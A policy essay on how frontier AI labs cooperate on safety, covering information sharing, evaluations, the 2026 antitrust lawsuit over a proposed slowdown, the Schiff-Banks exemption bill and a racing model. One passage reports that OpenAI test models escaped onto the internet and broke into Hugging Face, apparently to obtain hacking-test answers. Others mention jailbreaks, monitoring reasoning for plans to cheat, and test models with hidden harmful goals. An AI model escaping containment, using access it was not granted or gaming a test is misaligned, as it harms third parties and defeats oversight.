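The labs started by pooling warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for work on AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A typical flaw is a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. A lab that finds one has little to gain from fixing only its own model and leaving competitors exposed, and a disaster involving any company's model could bring new regulation on all of them.

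By February 2026 members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports concrete improvements at these companies but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange has achieved.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients to using shared information for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and training them to be safer. Nobody can fully enforce such a rule. An engineer who hears that a competitor's unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack unaided also learns that such a model is possible and that the competitor has one. Reports of dangerous capabilities therefore reveal more than reports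 of jailbreaks do.

The Forum has also taken on work with an openly commercial purpose. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using it to detect competitors that train their own models on the answers of American models. Like the members of the VLSI project and Sematech, the three companies had a foreign competitor in common. FDD (2026), a Washington research group, found that antitrust law made them cautious even in this work.

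### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a lab may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If labs used the same tests, they would avoid some duplicate work and could compare their results. The tests have some commercial value, because engineers can train a model to do better at whatever they can measure. Labs also have to keep the questions secret. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well only because it was trained on them.

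In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems and a tendency to make up facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one of them, o3, better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. The comparison is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3.

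Both companies tested only models that were already on sale, so neither had to show its competitor anything about its next product. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that they may have feared that going further would draw attention from regulators. A desire to protect commercial secrets could explain the choice equally well.

AI labs have shown an outside evaluator more than OpenAI and Anthropic had shown each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and sells no competing model, has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its first report on risks from AI agents inside the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read those models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for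 each company, which then decided what non-public evidence METR could release.

### Security, Project Glasswing and cryptography

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without having paid to train it. A lab that improves its security protects itself first, but it also protects its competitors and the public from what a thief might do with the model. Better security brings in little revenue, although some business customers may prefer a careful supplier. Labs can share general methods and warnings widely, but probably not the layout of their own systems, because a detailed description of a lab's defences would also help an attacker.

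Labs can also help secure other companies' software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead it gave more than 40 companies access through Project Glasswing, on condition that they use the model only to find and fix flaws in important software. The companies include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. The partners exchange security information and good practices, but Anthropic alone owns the model, so the project resembles a supplier's arrangement with selected customers more than a research consortium.

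In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, Madhavi Singh argues that Glasswing favours insiders. Google can repair its browser before smaller competitors can repair theirs, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms lack. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical. Sematech's members had a similar advantage when they received new machines months before other chipmakers. Anthropic has a better excuse for excluding companies, since everyone with access to Mythos could also use it to attack. But that does not justify unclear criteria, and Anthropic could still admit more small companies that meet the same security conditions.

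Singh also mentions critics who think the warnings about Mythos were marketing, and recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous but later released it without large-scale harm. Later discoveries make that suspicion about Mythos less plausible. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027.

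The two companies coordinated their announcement but did the research separately. The duplication was useful in this case because it confirmed that the danger was real and gave the government reason to expect that others would find the same weaknesses. Neither company is publishing its methods, and both have restricted access to the findings. Anthropic described earlier attacks much more openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* because those attacks did not threaten any system in use. The most dangerous results are therefore poor candidates for a large consortium, even when they have little commercial value, because each additional member increases the risk of a leak.

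### Alignment methods and the overlap with products

Competing labs have published together on one method in alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. Many models write out their reasoning in words before answering, so a person or another program can check it for signs of a plan to cheat or cause harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations warned that new ways of training could make this reasoning unreadable, and urged developers to consider that risk when deciding how to train a model.

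If keeping a model's reasoning readable makes it perform slightly worse, a lab that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't. All the labs might accept the worse performance if they expected the others to do the same, but the paper committed none of them to anything.

Labs find it harder to share a safety method that also makes their models better. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. In tests OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT. A lab that made a comparable discovery now would have a strong commercial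 reason to keep it secret, even if sharing it could make other labs' models safer.

Interpretability findings are also hard to share because they can have commercial value. If researchers find the process inside a model that leads it to invent sources, they can use the discovery to make it invent fewer, and customers will pay more for the improved model. Methods that only block or monitor a model are easier to share because they add cost or make the model less useful. Even so, a lab with a very reliable monitor could sell its models for riskier jobs, such as running a company's computer systems.

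Labs could share unpublished alignment work privately. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that company lawyers and press officers would approve this more readily than publication, because it carries less risk of embarrassment. But private sharing still carries commercial risk, since competitors are best able to use the results.

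### When the evidence is itself a trade secret

Sometimes a lab cannot explain how great a danger is without helping its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic showed METR's evaluators data on training and computing, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, and let them interview staff. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

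Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the cuts included an analysis of bottlenecks. Governments and the public would want to know what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D, but a competitor that learned, for instance, that Anthropic was short of good training exercises rather than chips could adjust its own spending to match.

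METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed. This is a limitation because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts cannot offer their own.

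Faster progress also makes secrets more valuable. If models improve twice as fast as before, a finding that saves a competitor three months gives it as much progress as six months used to. Competitors may also rediscover the finding sooner, which would shorten the advantage, but a lab cannot count on that when deciding what to share.

### Computing power and standards

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) proposes that labs share computing power for safety work, so that small labs can run large tests and big labs are less tempted to neglect such tests. Unlike the other things labs could pool, such as research findings, a chip cannot be used by two labs at once. Pooling computing power therefore saves money only if some chips would otherwise stand idle or if the labs run one experiment instead of several.

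A lab that sets aside chips for safety research can't use them to build products, and much of the benefit of the research goes to others. Labs therefore have reason to set aside too few, and a common minimum contribution like Sematech's would help. But a lab could make its contribution and then cut its own safety computing by the same amount. To prevent this, members would also have to report how much computing they use for their own safety research. They may not want to, because the size of a lab's experiments is a clue to the size of its models.

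Standards give away much less, because a lab can agree to run certain tests before releasing a model, or to report certain incidents, without explaining how it trained the model. A lab has little reason to adopt a strict standard alone, because its releases would be delayed while its competitors went ahead. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) adds that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and has no means of enforcement. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies were nonetheless planning their own standards body in September 2026. The commercial danger is that one lab gets its own methods written into the standard, as Webre feared chipmakers would.

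### Training methods and models

Labs duplicate more spending on training than on anything else, so pooling it would save the most money. They also have the most to lose by pooling it, because a better training method can give a lab a better model than its competitors have, and the lab cannot take the method back after sharing it.

Labs could still jointly build models they did not intend to sell. Felstead suggests doing this for safety tests and comparisons. For example, the labs could train a small model with a hidden harmful goal and see whose methods detected it. They could use old training techniques, because the model would not have to be good at anything else.

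| Work | Who gains if one lab does it alone | Commercial advantage | What leaks when labs share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and incident reports | That lab, while the others stay exposed | Small | Weaknesses, and sometimes what an unreleased model can do |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The lab and the public | Small to moderate, since tests can guide training | Test questions, and results for unreleased models |
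| Security of weights | The lab, its competitors and the public | Small | Details of defences that could help an attacker |
| Interpretability and alignment methods | Everyone, but especially the lab if its products improve | Small for monitoring, large for methods that improve the model | Clues to how models work and how to improve them |
| Computing for safety research | Mostly others | Small from the research, but the chips could earn money elsewhere | The size and subject of experiments |
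| Standards | Mostly the public, while the lab bears the delay | Small, unless the standard favours one lab's methods | Little |
| Training methods and models | The lab | Very large | What the lab sells |

### A club, an institute or a company

A members' club would look much like the Frontier Model Forum. The labs would keep their own staff, computers and results, and a small office would run secure channels and hold meetings. This suits drafting standards and sharing threat reports, which has to happen quickly and needs no joint laboratory. A club is cheap and easy to join, but its members decide what to tell each other, so if one conceals a serious incident, the others may never find out. Members would also be poor judges of whether a standard had been met, since each would be voting on its competitors and expecting their votes in return.

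A neutral institute would have its own researchers and secure computers. It could test each lab's unreleased models, check the lab's security and study alignment. IMEC's division between shared and private projects would suit this work. For example, all the labs could pay for a programme to develop a better test for biological risks, and the institute could then apply the test to each lab's next model under a separate contract. The labs would share the test and its general lessons, but each result would go only to the lab concerned and perhaps to a government.

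METR already does some of this, but it depends on the labs for access to their models and lets them remove information from what it publishes. An institute with public funding and a legal right of access would be in a stronger position. But unlike IMEC, which owns the processes it works on, an AI institute would have to borrow the most capable models from the labs or pay to train one itself. Its staff would also know several labs' secrets, which would make them attractive to recruiters and spies.

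A joint company would make most sense for something the labs could all buy, such as time in a highly secure data centre built for safety experiments. The company could charge each lab for its usage, and the labs would not have to agree on every experiment. Its engineers would need to keep each lab's work separate, as IMEC's engineers do for their customers.

The labs could also set up a joint company to train a frontier model. Unlike Noetra's owners, frontier labs mainly sell access to the model itself, so a shared model would replace the product they compete on. They could still design different applications and set their own prices, but buyers unhappy with the model's abilities or safety would find the same model at every lab.

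## The 2026 dispute over AI labs coordinating on safety

AI labs could also cooperate by agreeing to slow down, which would not require a shared laboratory, staff or model. In September 2026 the leaders of four American AI companies said publicly that the industry should do this, and within a week some of their customers sued them for it. Much of the argument since then has treated all safety cooperation alike, although American antitrust law is far more lenient toward competitors who share warnings or do research together than toward competitors who agree to hold back their products.

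### From the employees' statement to the September talks

In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic thought pausing alone would only change which company was in front. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its development.

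On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

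Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to Fortune (2026). About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. Those who signed did not all agree on what to do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

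In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

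In an essay published on September 12, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. He thought the US government should mediate talks between the labs, or at least enable them, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," which is much less than permission to slow down together.

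Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said the same day that they agreed. Two days later Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

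President Trump had attacked the campaign the day before, calling fears that AI threatens human existence "a hoax". His opposition makes the antitrust agencies unlikely to help with a slowdown. But his administration had backed another kind of cooperation in April, when it promised to help companies coordinate against foreign firms that copy their models, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

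### The lawsuit

On September 18 four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. In their view, an agreement to improve AI more slowly gives people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini less for their money. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

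The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, executives will have good reason never to ask publicly whether a form of cooperation is legal.

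The plaintiffs' main difficulty is probably that the alleged agreement is vague. None of the executives is reported to have said how much the companies would slow down, for how long, or on which models. A court could decide that the four executives expressed similar opinions without agreeing to anything. Lehane's remarks help the plaintiffs because they confirm private contact between competitors, but he said the talks were about safety and did not mention a joint limit on development.

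Harm would also be hard to measure. In an invented example, a joint delay keeps a better model from 10 million subscribers for six months, and each would have valued the improvement at $5 a month. The harm would be $300 million, and triple damages would be $900 million. To win that sum, the plaintiffs would have to show when the better model would have come out without the agreement.

The plaintiffs object to the companies making the decision themselves, not to their asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled in the case by early December 2026.

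### Sharing, researching and slowing down

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and lets firms that notify the government avoid triple damages. The act covers exchanges of research information, so labs could use it for a venture to share jailbreaks or test results, as long as they left out commercial details that the work did not require.

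Just Security argues that notification rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers who find an urgent problem need to call their counterparts at once, without a formal contract. The labs could perhaps avoid this problem by giving notice of a standing venture in advance and defining it to include such calls. They would still risk triple damages for a call about something outside the venture's stated purpose.

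Joint safety research fits the Act best. If two labs develop a test for biological risks together, they are doing the kind of work Congress intended the Act to cover, and a court would have to weigh the project's benefits before ruling it illegal.

The Act does not cover an agreement to slow down, even one written into a joint research contract. It excludes promises not to train larger models, because these restrict each lab's own research, and promises to delay a release, because these concern how each lab markets its own product. A registered venture could probably study which capabilities are dangerous and publish its findings, provided each lab then decided for itself whether to stop.

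### Why a pause may be an output restriction

If the cement makers in a region agree to shut one kiln each, cement becomes scarce and its price rises. Courts normally treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, so the companies' reasons are no defense. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause takes the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

The labs could reply that they would limit only the improvement of their models and would keep selling existing ones to anyone who wanted them. A judge might hesitate to condemn such an unfamiliar agreement without a full inquiry. But slower improvement can harm customers just as higher prices do, and the *Buist* plaintiffs allege this harm.

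The labs might lose even after a full inquiry. In the 1978 case about engineers, a professional society had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

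The risk depends heavily on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
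|---|---|---|
| Each lab, under public pressure | Low | The labs have not agreed to anything |
| An auditor that each lab hires separately | Medium | One lab's failed test still stops its competitors |
| The labs, under a contract with each other | High | They have promised each other to supply less |
| Congress, through a law that sets the thresholds | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

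OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident belongs in the first row. A lab that pauses alone is legally safe but may fall behind its competitors. A joint pause is more likely to last if the labs make firm commitments, check on each other and punish cheating, but these measures also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

An auditor may be the best compromise available without a new law, particularly if it sets the tests itself and each lab can end its contract freely. This would not remove the legal risk, because a court may treat the separate contracts as one agreement if every lab signs only because it knows the others are signing.

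### What the Schiff-Banks bill would allow

On July 23, before the employees published their statement, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Two members of the House, one from each party, joined them. The bill would exempt some cooperation from antitrust law, whereas the 1984 Act mainly reduces what firms pay if they lose an antitrust suit.

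The exemption would apply to six risks. The first is that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. The second is that AI helps someone build or use weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The third is that it disrupts critical infrastructure, and the fourth is that it escapes the control of the people responsible for it. The fifth is that AI improves itself in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely, and the sixth is that outsiders gain unauthorised access to it.

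Companies could share information about these risks without notifying anyone. They could also give each other "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the exemption would probably cover much joint safety research. Recipients would have to use the assistance for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that named the specific risk and described the restriction. For example, the companies might write that their next models could automate AI research and that nobody yet knows how to monitor those models while they do it. "AI is moving too fast" would presumably be too general.

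| | 1984 Act | Likely test under ordinary law | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Applies if the exchange is part of a research venture | Rule of reason | Exempt without notice |
| Joint safety research | Applies | Rule of reason | Probably exempt if it concerns a listed risk |
| Agreeing to slow down | Does not apply | Possibly illegal per se | Exempt after notice |

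The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the labs would have to prove that it applied. They would need to show that they had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving any other purpose. People could still sue, and the labs might have to hand over internal documents to prove their motives. A lab short of chips, for instance, would benefit commercially from a joint delay, and a plaintiff would say that this was why it agreed.

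Under the bill, the exemption for sharing information does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The bill has no such list for joint delays, so the requirement of an exclusive purpose would have to rule out such conduct. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop a sincere delay if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps by letting a Chinese developer catch up.

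The notice requirement is weak because the companies would not need approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no limit on how long they could delay a product. The government would also have to keep the notice secret, although it publishes notices under the 1984 Act. Secrecy makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to postpone a product. The bill could have required a public summary that left out the dangerous details.

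In September one unnamed person told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. The bill apparently had not passed by mid-November, when antitrust specialists were still debating whether to have an exemption, and there is no sign that it has passed since. It would probably not help the defendants in *Buist* even if it did pass, because the exemption requires notice before a slowdown begins.

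### Is a waiver necessary?

Contributors to Just Security who advised the bill's sponsors argue that only Congress can give companies enough certainty. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect foreign copying of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. The *Buist* lawsuit strengthens the argument for legislation, since private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views.

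It is unclear whether antitrust law stops the labs from coordinating. They may prefer to keep their secrets anyway, and citing legal advice looks better than admitting they fear losing customers. OpenAI had previously suggested that antitrust concerns were a barrier, but in September it was holding talks without a waiver.

Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November thought guidance would be enough. The agencies can publish general rules or tell companies whether they would challenge a particular plan. They can also revise guidance as the technology changes, whereas an exemption written by Congress might soon become obsolete. But answers about particular plans often take months, and guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit. Guidance would be most useful for information sharing, where a company that follows it would probably win in court anyway.

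Lehane and some of the Chamber's specialists think existing law is sufficient. Courts can tell a shared safety test from a price-fixing scheme, and one specialist suggested that a standards organisation could handle safety within the current rules. This argument is convincing for tests and warnings but much less so for a joint pause, because a court that applied the per se rule would not consider whether the pause made anyone safer.

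Others suspect that the labs want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The economic models give this suspicion some support. In these models, firms that agree to do less research earn more when little of that research leaks to competitors. AI labs that slowed down together could postpone expensive training runs and keep charging for their existing models without worrying that a competitor would release a better one.

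However, companies forming a cartel would be unlikely to ask publicly for auditors and government mediation. More than 1,200 employees, including many safety researchers, also signed the July statement, and even the *Buist* plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. But sincere people can make an agreement that happens to be profitable, so the "exclusive purpose" test in the Schiff-Banks bill may be the wrong one. Courts could more easily check whether a pause addressed a specific danger, had an end date and left the decision to restart to someone other than the labs. The bill requires only the first of these.

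## Whether a consortium of AI labs would slow a race or entrench it

An antitrust exemption would allow AI labs to slow down together, but it would not make them want to. The chip consortia are a poor guide to whether a joint organisation would help, because the members of the VLSI project and Sematech wanted to go faster and catch a foreign competitor. Many people who propose cooperation between AI labs want the labs to slow down, so that there is more time for safety work before the next generation of models.

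The government that convenes the labs may not want to slow the race. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary cooperation with frontier labs because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a version without a ceremony. On September 29 he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

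### Four reasons to expect less racing

Racing is a collective action problem. All the labs might be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to lose by doing so alone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep racing. Supporters of a consortium think it could change this in several ways.

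A consortium could save labs the money and computing power they now spend on duplicate work, and they could use the savings for safety. But a lab in a race would probably put the savings into its next model. The safety benefit therefore depends on members committing the savings to safety, or on the joint work itself being safety research.

Labs that can see each other's work may also be less afraid of falling behind. A lab that wrongly believes its competitor is a month from a breakthrough may rush unnecessarily. But if the competitor really is that close, a lab that finds out has more reason to hurry.

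Members could share the cost of safety work too. If five labs split a $50 million testing programme equally, each pays $10 million and may be more willing to take part. But if the tests delay every release by two months, each lab still waits the full two months, and in a race that delay may cost it much more than the tests do.

Finally, a consortium would give labs somewhere to agree on limits. A lab willing to wait if others did needs a way to find out whether they would. But each lab can still gain by breaking the agreement, and American antitrust law makes it risky for the labs to enforce a joint limit themselves.

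One lab's voluntary commitment suggests why an agreement might matter. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much such measures would delay two milestones.

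| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these median estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that an industry-wide rule would have to be much stricter than Anthropic's experiment to gain a year.

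Competition can also encourage caution. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that competing labs have reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. A consortium with a common safety standard could weaken this kind of competition if members treated the standard as the most they had to do.

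### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

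A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a competitor is worth s × e to it, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, or se/μ = 1/n, which gives

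s = μ / en

If this figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins. Its safety is Δ/e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team has nothing to gain by taking bigger risks to overtake it. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. In a third version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk.

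The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know it is behind has no reason to gamble, and a leader has no reason to respond to a close competitor it cannot see. But public information can be safer than private information. When μ is only 0.5, cutting precautions matters more than skill, and two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67 percent risk if everything is public and a 78 percent risk if each knows only its own capability.

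A consortium could both reveal its members' capabilities and reduce the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and starting joint projects to reduce enmity. The two teams in the first row each know only their own capability. If a consortium made both capabilities public and changed nothing else, the risk would rise from 33 to 42 percent. Enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.76 to bring the risk back to 33 percent. If enmity fell to 0.5, the consortium would reduce the risk to 23 percent.

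The model leaves out much of what a consortium would do. Its teams cannot share safety research to make precautions easier, and they cannot see each other's precautions without also seeing each other's capabilities. It also assumes that only the first AI matters. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does give labs a reason to be careful about showing competitors their progress.

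### How pooling can use up a lead

Sharing can also shrink the leading lab's lead. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, so it can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first. If it shares its training methods and the competitor gets four months closer, the leader has only two months for safety.

This may still be worthwhile if the labs also share research that speeds up safety work. In the following example, a lab working alone would need eight months to make its next model safe.

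| What the labs share | Leader's lead | Safety work needed | Time missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Safety and training methods | 2 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Safety methods only | 5 months | 5 months | None |

Sharing helps the leader finish its safety work only if it shortens that work by more than it shortens the lead. The third row is a hypothetical case in which rivals learn a little about building better models from the safety methods, which shortens the lead by one month. Sharing a method that greatly improves both safety and performance could shorten it by much more.

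If two rival labs make a binding agreement to wait, they can wait until the nearest outsider is about to catch up, however small the lead of one over the other. For a consortium of American labs, that outsider is probably Chinese. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it to improve alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Whether an American consortium could gain enough time depends largely on which of them is right about how difficult alignment is.

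### How a consortium could entrench its members

Even if a consortium slowed the race, it could protect its members from new competitors. The Trump administration accused AI companies of seeking such protection when they requested a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An antitrust specialist consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

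Even a well-meant standard could hurt smaller labs. If the required audits and security cost $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a lab with $100 million would spend half. Open developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, could not comply with a rule that members keep their weights secret. Such a rule might be right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But labs that sell access to their models would gain from it commercially, so they should not decide which models it covers.

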